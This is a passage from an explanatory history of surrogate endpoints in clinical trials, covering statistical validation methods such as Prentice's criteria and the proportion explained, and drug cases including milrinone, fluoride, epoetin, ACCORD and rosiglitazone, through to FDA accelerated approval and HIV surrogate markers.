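*Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases* (Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin, 1992) turned the criterion into a procedure for yes-or-no outcomes. Researchers first check whether the treatment effect differs between patients with different values of the surrogate. If it does, they have strong evidence against independence and can stop. Otherwise they estimate the adjusted effect, which is the treatment effect among patients with the same value of the surrogate, and test whether it differs from zero.

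A significant adjusted effect is evidence against the surrogate, but a non-significant one is much less informative, because the trial may have been too small to detect an effect. Freedman and colleagues accept that a non-significant result shows only that the data are "not inconsistent" with independence.

The invented drug gives an idea of how weak this test is. At the error rates used in the earlier sample-size calculations, a trial needs about 3,400 patients per arm to detect a fall in deaths from 4.5% to 3.0%. Suppose the drug also does half a percentage point of direct harm. In a trial of that size, the test of independence would miss the harm about 85% of the time, and the marker would pass. To detect the harm with 90% power, the trial would need roughly 45,000 patients per arm, more than ten times as many as it needs to detect the fall in deaths, which is the measurement the surrogate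 was supposed to replace.

Freedman and colleagues wanted a measure that would say how good a surrogate was, and proposed the proportion of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains:

proportion explained = 1 − (adjusted effect ÷ unadjusted effect)

The unadjusted effect is the ordinary difference between the arms. If the surrogate accounts for all of it, the adjusted effect is zero and the proportion is 1. They suggested accepting a surrogate if the lower end of the proportion's 95% confidence interval was above a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.75.

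Their example was a trial of the cholesterol-lowering drug cholestyramine in 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol and no symptoms of heart disease. Over an average of 7.4 years, 6.9% of the men on the drug had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 8.8% of those on placebo. Cholesterol after one year was clearly related to risk. About 16% of the men still above 330 milligrams per decilitre had one of these events, twice the overall rate.

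The drug's effect, measured as the log of the odds ratio, was −0.261 before adjustment for cholesterol and −0.131 after it, so cholesterol explained 0.50 of the benefit. The adjusted effect was not significant, so cholesterol passed the test of independence. But the 95% confidence interval for the proportion explained ran from 0.07 to 5.91, which Freedman and colleagues called too wide to be useful. They still found the result encouraging for drugs that work like cholestyramine.

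They also gave reasons to expect a proportion below 1 even if the drug worked entirely through cholesterol. A reading at one year does not represent seven years of exposure, and total cholesterol may stand in for a more specific blood fat that does the damage. Cholesterol also varies from day to day, so when researchers adjust for a single reading, they remove only part of the effect that comes through cholesterol. The rest looks like a separate effect of the drug, which can make a good surrogate look mediocre.

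The interval is wide mostly because the denominator of the fraction, the benefit of cholestyramine, was very uncertain. The benefit was only about twice its standard error (the usual measure of the uncertainty in an estimate). Freedman and colleagues calculated that the effect on the true outcome should be at least four times its standard error. At that level, a trial has about a 92% chance of showing that a perfect surrogate explains at least half of the effect, compared with 39% at twice the standard error. Even an effect of eight standard errors gives only a 73% chance of showing that it explains three-quarters. The cholestyramine trial would have needed about 13,000 men to reach four standard errors. Buyse and Molenberghs object that researchers with such strong evidence about the true outcome would hardly need a surrogate.

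The measure has a worse defect than imprecision. In the original version of the invented drug, with no direct harm, the adjusted effect is zero and the proportion explained is 1, as it should be. With 4 points of direct harm, the unadjusted effect is a rise of 2.5 points in deaths (from 4.5% to 7.0%) and the adjusted effect is a rise of 4 points:

1 − (4 ÷ 2.5) = −0.6

With half a point of harm, the treated death rate is 3.5%. The unadjusted effect is a fall of 1 point, while the adjusted effect is a rise of half a point:

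1 − (0.5 ÷ −1.0) = 1.5

The formula can give values such as −60% or 150%, which make no sense as the share of an effect that a surrogate explains. In every version of the drug, clearing the marker lowers mortality by 1.5 points, and the formula divides this by the total effect. The result lies between 0 and 1 only if any other effect of the drug also lowers mortality. If direct harm almost cancels the benefit, the total is close to zero and the ratio becomes very large, whether positive or negative. It is 15 with 1.4 points of harm and −15 with 1.6 points. A large enough trial of the drug with half a point of harm would give a narrow interval around 1.5, well above the 0.75 threshold for acceptance, so the marker would pass even though the drug was causing deaths that the marker did not show.

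Such values occur in practice. Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*, obtained 1.34 when they used time until ovarian cancer progressed as a surrogate for survival. In a schizophrenia trial comparing two schedules for the same drug, they obtained −0.94, with an infinitely wide confidence interval. The value also depends on the scale. Freedman and colleagues showed that the same pair of adjusted and unadjusted effects could give 0.50 on the log-odds scale and 0.73 on another reasonable scale.

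### Relative effect and adjusted association

Buyse and Molenberghs concluded that the proportion explained mixed together things that researchers should report separately, and they proposed two replacements.

The relative effect is the treatment's effect on the true outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate. In the harmless version of the invented drug, the drug lowers the share of patients with the marker by 60 percentage points and the death rate by 1.5 points, so the relative effect is 1.5 ÷ 60 = 0.025. A researcher who trusted this number would predict that a similar drug that cleared the marker from 40% of patients would lower the death rate by 1 point.

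The adjusted association measures how closely the surrogate and the true outcome go together among patients on the same treatment. It is the individual-level association with the effect of treatment removed. In the example it is the 2.5-point gap in risk between patients with and without the marker. (For yes-or-no measures, Buyse and Molenberghs used odds ratios in both calculations. Simple differences make the arithmetic easier to follow here, but on the odds-ratio scale the association would shift somewhat as direct harm increased.)

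| Direct harm from the drug | Deaths, treated (4.5% untreated) | Proportion explained | Relative effect | Adjusted association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 1 | 0.025 | 2.5 points |
| Half a point | 3.5% | 1.5 | 0.017 | 2.5 points |
| 4 points | 7.0% | −0.6 | −0.042 | 2.5 points |

The last column stays the same whether the drug prevents deaths or causes them. The relative effect changes, and its sign shows whether patients benefit or are harmed when the marker clears, but a researcher can calculate it only after counting deaths.

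Buyse and Molenberghs tried both measures on a trial of interferon-alpha in 190 people with age-related macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys central vision. The true outcome was the loss of at least three lines on a sight chart after one year, and the surrogate was the loss of at least two lines after six months. The drug was harmful. At one year, 47 of 87 patients on interferon had lost at least three lines, compared with 39 of 103 on placebo. The odds ratio was 2.01 for the surrogate and 1.93 for the true outcome.

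Six-month vision passed every test based on Prentice's criteria, largely because the trial was small. The adjusted effect of treatment was not significant (p = 0.34), which seemed to support independence, but the proportion explained was only 0.45, with an interval from −0.30 to 4.35. Buyse and Molenberghs calculated that ten times as many patients with the same pattern of results would have narrowed the interval to between 0.22 and 0.75, and they would then have called the surrogate incomplete.

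The relative effect was 0.94, since the drug did about as much damage on one measure as on the other, but its interval ran from 0.20 to 3.15. The adjusted association was an odds ratio of 18.5 (8.9 to 38.8), and even the low end of that wide interval is a strong association. The relative effect is typically estimated less precisely because the effect of treatment comes from a single comparison between two groups, while every patient contributes evidence about the association between the surrogate and the outcome.

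Another weakness of the relative effect is that using it to predict a new drug's result assumes a constant ratio, so that a drug with twice the effect on the surrogate has twice the effect on the outcome. One trial cannot test this assumption, however many patients it enrols, because it provides only one pair of effects. Molenberghs and colleagues therefore argued for comparing effects across many trials or treatment centres, which is necessary to establish a trial-level association.

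### Objections to the criteria themselves

Critics also questioned the logic of the criteria. Berger (2004), in *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?*, pointed out that independence guarantees only that if the treatment changes the true outcome, it must also have changed the surrogate. Researchers who use a surrogate need the reverse inference, because they observe a change in the surrogate and want to conclude that patients benefit.

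Buyse and Molenberghs had already constructed a case of this kind. Their imaginary trial has 500 patients in each arm and a surrogate with three levels. The risk of the bad outcome at these levels is 20%, 50% and 80% in both arms, so independence holds exactly. The levels contain 50, 300 and 150 of the untreated patients, and 150, 100 and 250 of the treated patients. The treatment has moved 200 people out of the middle level, half to the safest level and half to the most dangerous. The surrogate has changed a lot, but 56% of patients in each arm have the bad outcome.

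Prentice had anticipated this and so excluded treatments whose effects on the surrogate cancel out. He thought the exclusion would usually be harmless, but that researchers would have to justify it from what they knew about the surrogate and risk. Effects cannot cancel out with a yes-or-no marker, because a treatment can only raise or lower the number of patients who have it. Cancellation is also unlikely if a drug lowers everybody's blood pressure and risk rises steadily with pressure. Berger's logic is right, but in most applications the greater danger is that independence does not hold.

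Begg and Leung (2000), in *On the Use of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Trials (with Discussion)*, thought the criterion was the fundamental problem. They were responding to Day and Duffy's 1996 proposal to compare breast cancer screening schedules by tumour features at diagnosis, and to predict deaths from those features. If independence held, this design would give nearly three times as much information about the effect on deaths as a trial that counted the deaths. Begg and Leung accepted the calculation but thought the reasoning behind it was flawed. It does seem absurd that a surrogate should be more informative about deaths than the deaths themselves, and stranger still that its advantage was smallest when it predicted death perfectly.

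Baker, Izmirlian and Kipnis (2005), in *Resolving paradoxes involving surrogate end points*, replied that Day and Duffy had assumed independence when estimating from the surrogate but not when estimating from observed deaths. An extra assumption makes any estimate look more precise, so the comparison was unequal. The paradox disappears if both estimates use the assumption or neither does. Begg and Leung had derived a similar paradox by a different route. Baker and colleagues attributed it to treating quantities estimated from earlier data as if they were known exactly.

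This reply settles the mathematics, but the invented drug shows why Begg and Leung were uneasy. Suppose a trial has 1,000 patients per arm, and earlier research has established the risks of 5% and 2.5% beyond doubt. Counting deaths gives an estimated reduction of 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 3.2. Counting markers and assuming independence gives the same estimate, with an interval from 1.4 to 1.6. If the drug also directly raises the risk of death by 4 points, the second method still gives the same estimate and interval, although the true effect is an increase of 2.5 points. All the added precision comes from the assumption of independence, and the marker data cannot show that the assumption is wrong.

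Baker and colleagues also point out that prediction doesn't require independence, contrary to a common belief. Researchers can predict deaths correctly even when treated and untreated patients have different risks at the same level of the surrogate, as long as earlier trials have established the risks for each group. In the example, someone who knew that the treated risks were 9% and 6.5% would predict the rise to 7.0%, but nobody knows those risks for a new drug.

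Alonso, Molenberghs and colleagues (2004), in *Prentice's Approach and the Meta-Analytic Paradigm*, showed that for measurements that follow a bell curve, such as many blood tests, Prentice's original definition holds only if the surrogate and the true outcome are perfectly correlated among patients on the same treatment. No realistic surrogate meets that standard. They also quote Prentice's comment on Begg and Leung's article, where he said he had proposed the framework "not to encourage their adoption in any particular setting" but to emphasise how special the circumstances must be before an early measure gives direct information about a later outcome. The criteria work well as a warning but have had less success as a checklist for approving surrogates. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes them as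 conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

A surrogate that satisfied every condition in a trial would have done so only for the treatments in that trial. Prentice hoped that researchers could extend the result to closely related treatments, and Buyse and Molenberghs warned against relying on it for a drug with a different mechanism. Suppose the marker had passed in a huge trial of the harmless version of the invented drug. If a rival company then produced a drug that also cut the share of patients with the marker from 80% to 20% but damaged the liver, researchers could not tell the two drugs apart from the marker alone.

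## 1990 to 2010: four ways a surrogate misleads, and drugs that showed each

Researchers can use Prentice's criteria to reject a surrogate, but the criteria don't explain why it fails. In *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996), Thomas Fleming and David DeMets set out the reasons as causal diagrams, and both were still teaching from a version of the diagrams in 2020.

### The four diagrams

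In the most favourable case, the disease changes the surrogate and the surrogate changes the true outcome, in a single causal chain. The drug acts on this chain before the surrogate, so its whole effect on the patient passes through the surrogate. Fleming and DeMets diagrammed four departures from this case.

In diagram A, the disease affects the surrogate and the outcome by separate paths. The two are therefore correlated, but a drug that changes only the surrogate does not help the patient. Fleming gave an example in a talk recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). Pregnant women with HIV are much less likely to infect their babies if they have more CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus attacks. But according to Fleming, raising the mother's CD4 count with the drug interleukin-2 does not reduce transmission.

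In diagram B, the disease leads to the outcome by several paths, and the drug acts only on the one that runs through the surrogate, so the surrogate makes the drug look better than it is. Fleming's talk included a proposal to judge antibiotics by whether they cleared a resistant bacterium from the gut in patients at risk of a bloodstream infection. The bacterium also lives on the skin, and a drug that cleared it from the gut might leave it there.

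In diagram C, the drug works by a path that bypasses the surrogate, or the surrogate is too insensitive to register the effect. Researchers may then discard a useful drug. DeMets and colleagues suspect that tumour shrinkage understates the benefit of checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that release the immune system to attack tumours. Much of that benefit comes late, after the scans used to measure response.

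Diagram D adds an arrow straight from the drug to the outcome, outside the disease process. Fleming puts the heart-rhythm drugs tested in CAST in this group.

A trial cannot show which diagram is right, because it measures only the net effect of everything the drug does. Fleming imagines a diabetes drug that cuts heart attacks and strokes by exactly the amount its effect on blood sugar predicts. That match would not prove that blood sugar explained the benefit, because the drug might also have a hidden benefit and a hidden harm that cancel out. Assigning a drug to a diagram therefore takes biological knowledge, which is often incomplete.

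### Milrinone and the stronger heartbeat

In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs. Around 1990, 40% of patients with the most severe form died within a year, according to DeMets's lecture slides, *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*. The drug milrinone makes the heart muscle contract harder by blocking an enzyme that breaks down cyclic AMP, a chemical messenger inside cells. In short studies, it increased the heart's output, and patients felt better and could exercise for longer.

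The PROMISE Study Research Group (1991) tested whether milrinone also helped patients live longer, and reported the results in *Effect of oral milrinone on mortality in severe chronic heart failure*. The group randomly assigned 561 patients to milrinone and 527 to a placebo, in addition to standard drugs, and designed the trial to detect a 25% fall in mortality. After a median of six months, mortality was 28% higher on milrinone, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 61%. Among patients with the worst symptoms, it was 53% higher. Patients on milrinone also fainted and went into hospital more often, and no subgroup lived longer.

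The confidence interval barely excludes no effect, so the size of the harm is uncertain, but a benefit close to what the investigators hoped for is very unlikely. Doctors largely stopped using milrinone outside acute care, according to *Home Inotropes in Advanced Heart Failure*.

DeMets also covers vesnarinone, another drug that strengthens the heartbeat. In an early trial, a dose of 120 mg improved symptoms and exercise tolerance, but the investigators stopped that arm after 16 deaths against 6 on placebo. The surrogates had misled researchers about that dose. A dose of 60 mg improved neither, yet only 13 of 239 patients on it died, compared with 33 of 238 on placebo. This apparent survival benefit rested on only 46 deaths, and a larger trial of 3,833 patients, published in 1998, found higher mortality on 60 mg than on placebo.

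Fleming assigns milrinone to diagram D. The PROMISE investigators said they did not know how the drug did harm. A later review, *Cardiac Cyclic Nucleotide Phosphodiesterases*, proposes that blocking the enzyme makes heart muscle cells die, which would fit the diagram. However, the drug might instead do harm by driving a failing heart too hard. In that case, the stronger pumping that the surrogate measures would itself cause the harm. None of the four diagrams describes that well, because they show what affects what but not whether more of the surrogate is always better.

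### Fluoride and denser bone

Older women with thin bones break them more often, and sodium fluoride stimulates the cells that make new bone. In a trial published in 1990, Lawrence Riggs and colleagues randomly assigned 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis and previous vertebral fractures to take fluoride or a placebo for four years. Both groups also took calcium.

In the women on fluoride, bone density rose by 35% in the lower spine and 12% in the neck of the thigh bone. But they had 163 new vertebral fractures, compared with 136 on placebo, and 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24. The difference in vertebral fractures could easily be due to chance. DeMets's slides list it as statistically significant, but the trial's own report does not. The difference in other fractures is much harder to attribute to chance, although only 135 women completed the trial.

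Robert Lindsay discussed the result in an editorial, *Fluoride and Bone* (1990). Most of the extra fractures outside the spine were incomplete (the bone had cracked without breaking through), and some were found because the women had leg pain. Complete fractures were still twice as common on fluoride. Lindsay concluded that a gain in bone mass from fluoride could not stand in for a reduction in fractures, whatever the dose or preparation. Haguenauer, Welch and Shea (2000), in *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures*, pooled the available trials and found that fluoride did not reduce vertebral fractures and that higher doses increased fractures elsewhere.

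Bone strength depends on the bone's mineral content and its structure. Diagram B would fit if fluoride added mineral but left the damaged structure unrepaired. That would explain why spinal fractures did not fall, but not why other fractures tripled. Fluoride also enters the mineral crystals and alters their size and structure, and the new bone can be disorganised. This is a direct harm of the drug, so diagram D better fits the extra fractures.

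Another, more mundane explanation is that density scans of other bones might have shown some of the harm that spine scans missed. Density rose in the spine, which is mostly spongy bone, but fell by 4% in the shaft of the radius, a forearm bone made mostly of hard outer bone.

### Interferon gamma and the test that hardly moved

In chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited disorder, white blood cells swallow bacteria but cannot kill them properly, so children with the disease suffer severe infections. Researchers thought interferon gamma, a protein that activates immune cells, might restore the killing. Fleming recalled in his talk that the researchers planned to use a laboratory test of bacterial killing as the trial's main measure. A trial that counted infections would have meant giving half of the children three placebo injections a week for many months.

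The researchers worried that the test might mislead them, so they counted infections in a placebo-controlled trial of 128 patients that was planned to last a year. In early results, interferon gamma reduced serious infections by 70% but had no effect on bacterial killing. If the laboratory test had been the main measure, the researchers would have concluded that the drug did not work.

This is diagram C, but how the drug helps is unclear. Fleming suggested that it might increase the uptake of antibiotics, which would be a separate path, or that it might improve killing too slightly for the test to detect. If the second explanation is correct, the researchers had the biology right and needed a better test.

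A surrogate can also give a false negative when researchers look at it too early. DeMets's slides describe a trial that compared tight and ordinary blood sugar control in 1,441 people with diabetes. One surrogate, the number of microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the retina), at first moved in the wrong direction under tight control. Over an average of six years, tight control clearly reduced visual impairment and the need for laser surgery.

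### Raising haemoglobin in kidney disease

Failing kidneys produce too little erythropoietin, the hormone that stimulates the bone marrow to make red blood cells. This leaves patients anaemic, with too little haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Manufactured versions of the hormone, such as epoetin, correct the anaemia and reduce the need for transfusions. Patients with higher haemoglobin had fewer heart problems and lived longer, so many doctors expected full correction to be better than partial.

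A trial in dialysis patients, published in 1998, cast doubt on this. Its surrogate was haematocrit, the share of blood volume made up of red cells. Fleming reported that in both the standard-dose and high-dose arms, each 10-point increase in haematocrit went with a 30% lower risk of death. The high dose raised haematocrit by nearly 10 points, so a doctor would have predicted at least 25% fewer deaths. Instead the death rate was about 30% higher, although the difference was not statistically significant. Haematocrit predicted survival within each arm but wrongly predicted which arm would have fewer deaths, as the blood marker did for the invented drug that damaged the liver.

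*Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Singh, Szczech and colleagues, 2006) reported the CHOIR trial, which gave epoetin to patients not yet on dialysis. The investigators randomly assigned 715 patients to a target haemoglobin level of 13.5 grams per decilitre and 717 to a target of 11.3. The main outcome was death, heart attack, stroke or hospital admission for heart failure. The investigators hoped the higher target would reduce these events by 25%, but over a median of 16 months 125 patients in the high-target group had one, against 97 in the low-target group. The hazard ratio was 1.34 (1.03 to 1.74). Quality of life improved about equally in both groups.

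CHOIR had weaknesses. Patients and doctors knew the targets, and 38% of patients left early without having an event, many because they began dialysis. The high-target group also happened to include more people with a history of high blood pressure or bypass surgery. But other trials also suggested harm or at least showed no benefit. *Normalization of hemoglobin level in patients with chronic kidney disease and anemia*, published the same year, reported a smaller trial with 58 cardiovascular events under full correction and 47 under partial correction, a difference that could be due to chance. In 2009 a placebo-controlled trial of a similar drug in 4,038 patients with diabetes and kidney disease found no overall difference in deaths and cardiovascular events, but 5.0% of treated patients had a stroke, compared with 2.6% on placebo.

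Fleming attributed the excess deaths in the dialysis trial partly to blood clots, an effect of the drug itself, which puts it in diagram D. CHOIR can't show whether the dose or the haemoglobin level caused the harm, because randomising patients to a haemoglobin target changes both together. Patients in the high-target group took nearly twice as much epoetin (11,215 units a week against 6,276), so the dose could have caused the harm. But a higher concentration of red cells also makes blood thicker, so the rise in haemoglobin, the surrogate itself, could have caused it instead.

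### ACCORD and normal blood sugar

Type 2 diabetes raises blood sugar, which doctors track by measuring glycated haemoglobin, the percentage of haemoglobin with sugar attached. It reflects the average blood sugar level over the previous two to three months. After adjustment for other risk factors, each extra percentage point is associated with 18% more cardiovascular events and 12% to 14% more deaths. *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes Study Group, 2008) tested whether lowering glycated haemoglobin to normal would prevent these events and deaths.

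The ACCORD trial enrolled 10,251 people who had cardiovascular disease or were at high risk of it. Half aimed for a glycated haemoglobin below 6.0%, using whatever combination of drugs it took, and the rest aimed for 7.0% to 7.9%. After a year the medians were 6.4% and 7.5%. Based on the observational figures, that 1.1-point gap should have meant about 12% or 13% fewer deaths. After 3.5 years, 257 people in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group. The hazard ratio was 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46), with one extra death for every 95 people treated intensively. The safety committee had the intensive regimen stopped 17 months early.

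Blood sugar did better as a surrogate for other outcomes. Non-fatal heart attacks fell by 24%. The main outcome combined these with non-fatal strokes and cardiovascular deaths, and its hazard ratio was 0.90 (0.78 to 1.04), which is compatible with the 17% reduction suggested by the observational figures. Earlier trials had shown that controlling blood sugar protects the eyes. ACCORD's bad result therefore concerns blood sugar as a surrogate for survival in high-risk patients treated to an aggressive target.

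Nobody has established why more people died. The intensive group took more drugs of every class, gained more weight (3.5 kg against 0.4 kg by the third year) and needed help for dangerously low blood sugar three times as often. The investigators classed only one death in each group as probably related to low blood sugar, and NEJM Journal Watch also reports that it accounted for few of the deaths. A later analysis found the excess deaths among patients whose glycated haemoglobin stayed above 7% despite intensive treatment. This is weak evidence against low blood sugar as the cause, because patients who respond poorly to treatment may differ in many ways from those who respond well.

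If a drug or combination of drugs caused the harm, ACCORD belongs in diagram D. If the speed or depth of the fall in blood sugar caused it, the harm came through the surrogate. ACCORD is the hardest of these cases to classify with confidence, because the trial compared two strategies without randomising their individual parts.

The harm also faded. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* followed 8,601 of the participants for a median of almost nine years after they joined. By then, deaths from all causes were about equal in the two groups, but the hazard ratio for cardiovascular death was still 1.20 (1.03 to 1.39).

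### The dispute over rosiglitazone

Rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, makes the body's tissues respond better to insulin. The FDA approved it in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007) later pooled 42 trials and found more heart attacks among people taking the drug.

According to NEJM Journal Watch, the trials covered 28,000 patients, mostly lasted 6 to 12 months, and gave an odds ratio of 1.43 for heart attack (p = 0.03) and 1.64 for cardiovascular death (p = 0.06). For rare events, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk. Only about 0.6% of patients had a heart attack, so the heart attack result depended on fewer than 200 people, and most of the trials were not designed to look for heart attacks. The increase amounts to roughly two extra heart attacks per 1,000 patients, which is a small risk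 for one patient but a serious one for a drug that millions of people took to avoid the complications of diabetes. Nissen and Wolski asked whether the FDA should approve diabetes drugs based on their effect on blood sugar at all.

The manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, was already running a long trial called RECORD. It compared rosiglitazone plus one standard diabetes drug with a combination of two standard drugs, metformin and a sulfonylurea, in 4,447 patients. Interim results in 2007 showed more heart failure with rosiglitazone but no increase in deaths, and there was too little data to tell whether it increased heart attacks. The final report in 2009 gave a hazard ratio of 1.14 for heart attack, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.63. That range includes both no increase and the 43% increase found in the meta-analysis.

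Doctors and patients in the RECORD trial knew who was taking which drug, and an FDA reviewer argued in 2010 that the trial's staff had handled some cases in ways that favoured rosiglitazone. That year the FDA restricted access to the drug and Europe banned it (Drug Topics, *FDA advisers recommend easing Avandia restrictions*). According to MDedge's *FDA lifts rosiglitazone prescribing restrictions*, the Duke Clinical Research Institute then re-examined the trial's patient records and found no significant difference in the combined rate of cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke. Heart attacks were somewhat more common on rosiglitazone, but strokes and cardiovascular deaths were somewhat less common.

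In June 2013, 13 of the FDA's advisers voted to modify the restrictions and 7 to remove them. The agency lifted most of them that November. Its notice, *Rosiglitazone-containing Diabetes Medicines* (2013), said recent data did not show a higher risk of heart attack with rosiglitazone than with the standard drugs. The American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013) quoted Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, as saying that "our level of concern is considerably reduced".

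The re-examination answered the charge that biased judgments had produced RECORD's result. But it could not recover events that nobody had recorded, and the trial was still too small to rule out a modest increase in heart attacks. The case that rosiglitazone causes heart attacks is weaker than it looked in 2007, but it has not been refuted. The increase in heart failure is much better established and is enough to put the drug in diagram D. The drug makes the body retain fluid, which strains a weak heart, and a blood sugar reading does not detect this.

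### The 2008 guidance and what it turned up

In December 2008, after the rosiglitazone meta-analysis and the early end of ACCORD's intensive regimen, the FDA issued guidance for developers of type 2 diabetes drugs. The agency could still approve a drug for lowering glycated haemoglobin, but the developer also had to show that the drug did not cause an unacceptable number of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths.

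To pass the test before approval, a drug needed the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its risk ratio to be below 1.8. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company had to run a further trial after approval to show it was below 1.3. Nissen and Wolski's estimate for heart attacks on rosiglitazone had an interval from 1.03 to 1.98, which would have failed even the looser limit.

These limits determine how large the trials must be. If a drug truly has no effect and the two groups are equal in size, the number of events a trial needs is approximately:

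events = 4 × (z₁ + z₂)² ÷ (ln margin)²

With 90% power, the squared sum is 10.51, as in the earlier sample-size calculations. Ruling out a ratio of 1.8 takes about 122 events, and ruling out 1.3 takes about 611. If 2% of patients have an event each year, 611 events require about 30,000 patient-years, such as 10,000 people followed for three years. Before 2008, companies had little reason to run such trials for a drug that already lowered blood sugar.

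The first large trials provided reassurance about heart attacks but little else. Then, in a 2015 trial, far fewer patients died on empagliflozin, which makes the kidneys pass sugar into the urine, than on placebo. A 2016 trial of liraglutide, which imitates a gut hormone, showed a smaller benefit.

| Drug and year of report | Patients | Fall in glycated haemoglobin, against placebo | Hazard ratio: cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke | Hazard ratio: admission for heart failure | Hazard ratio: death from any cause |
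|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin, 2013 | 16,492 | 0.2 to 0.3 points | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.11 |
| Empagliflozin, 2015 | 7,020 | 0.2 to 0.6 points | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Liraglutide, 2016 | 9,340 | 0.4 points | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The differences in blood sugar were small, partly because doctors could add other diabetes drugs in both arms. If deaths fall by 12% to 14% for each point drop in blood sugar, even the largest difference for empagliflozin predicts a reduction of no more than 8%, but the trial found 32%. Saxagliptin also lowered blood sugar, but more patients on it were hospitalized for heart failure (3.5% against 2.8%). The increase in deaths on saxagliptin could be due to chance.

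Empagliflozin is a case of diagram D in which the drug's own effects help the patient. Drugs of its class also reduce admissions for heart failure in people who do not have diabetes, so lower blood sugar cannot be the main reason they work. Researchers have proposed several other explanations, including the loss of salt and water and changes in how the heart uses fuel, but have not settled on one.

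In 2020 the FDA proposed replacing the guidance and dropping the fixed margins because none of the completed trials had found an increase in heart attacks or strokes. The FDA would ask companies to study more patients for longer before approval, including more people with heart or kidney disease, but would no longer require every new diabetes drug to have a trial large enough to detect effects like empagliflozin's.

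## 1992 to 2026: approving drugs on surrogates and checking them afterwards

In 1992, three years after CAST exposed the danger of trusting a surrogate, the FDA responded to the AIDS epidemic by adopting rules for approving drugs on unvalidated surrogates. Since 1962, US law had required companies to show that a drug worked before they could sell it. The trials this required delayed treatment for people who were dying, according to *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026). In October 1988, about a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs.

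The FDA approved zidovudine, the first AIDS drug, in 1987 based on deaths rather than a surrogate. When its main trial stopped early, 19 patients had died on placebo and one on the drug. Later drugs had to offer a benefit beyond what zidovudine already provided, so trials that counted deaths would have been larger and slower. The FDA approved didanosine in 1991 and zalcitabine in 1992 mainly because they raised patients' CD4 counts.

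The rules that followed drew on a distinction the FDA official Robert Temple had made in the 1980s. As the Institute for Progress describes it, "validated" surrogates could support full approval, while "reasonably likely" ones could support provisional use. Under the accelerated approval regulations of December 1992, a company could sell a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a reasonably likely surrogate, if it then ran a confirmatory trial. Congress wrote this route into law in 1997.

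### CD4 counts and viral load

HIV destroys CD4 cells, and people with fewer of them are closer to AIDS and death. This association is strong in individual patients, but the CD4 count was a poor predictor of whether a drug helped.

The Concorde trial, published in 1994, enrolled 1,749 people in Britain, Ireland and France who had HIV but no symptoms. Half took zidovudine immediately and half waited until they became ill. Within three months the immediate group's CD4 counts were about 30 cells per microlitre higher on average, and they stayed higher. After three years, 92% of the immediate group and 94% of the deferred group were alive, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

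Other trials had similar results. In their 1996 article, Fleming and DeMets counted eight trials in which treatment delayed AIDS or death, and CD4 counts had improved in seven of them. But the counts had also improved in six of the eight trials in which treatment delayed neither. Treatment therefore delayed AIDS or death in only seven of the 13 trials with improved CD4 counts, so an improved count predicted this benefit about as well as chance.

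In the mid-1990s laboratories began measuring viral load, the amount of HIV genetic material in the blood. Viral load is closer to the cause of the disease, since the drugs work by stopping the virus from multiplying. O'Brien, Hartigan and colleagues (1996) applied the proportion explained, the measure Freedman's group had proposed, to a trial comparing immediate with delayed zidovudine in US veterans. A large fall in viral load explained 59% of the drug's benefit, and combining it with a rise in CD4 count explained 79%. Both confidence intervals were very wide and extended above 100%, as they usually do with this measure.

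The stronger evidence came from better drugs. The FDA approved indinavir, one of the first protease inhibitors, in March 1996 because of its effects on viral load and CD4 counts. In a trial reported the following year, 1,156 patients took two older drugs, with or without indinavir. Of those who took all three drugs, 6% developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of those who took two. AIDS deaths in the United States fell by more than half between 1995 and 1997. By 2002 the FDA was accepting lasting suppression of the virus as grounds for full approval, so viral load had moved from a "reasonably likely" surrogate to a validated one.

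### What the law requires

The procedure has three stages: the approval, the confirmatory trial, and either full approval or withdrawal.

For the approval, a company must prove that its drug changes the surrogate, to the same standard of proof as for any other drug. The FDA then judges whether that change is "reasonably likely to predict" a benefit to patients. The FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guidance for companies, explains how the agency makes this judgment. The strongest support is a trial-level association from earlier drugs, especially ones closely related to the new drug. For rare diseases, the trials needed to establish such an association often do not exist, so the agency relies more on biology, animal experiments and observational data. The guidance also says that a correlation is not enough, and cites drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats without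 helping the heart.

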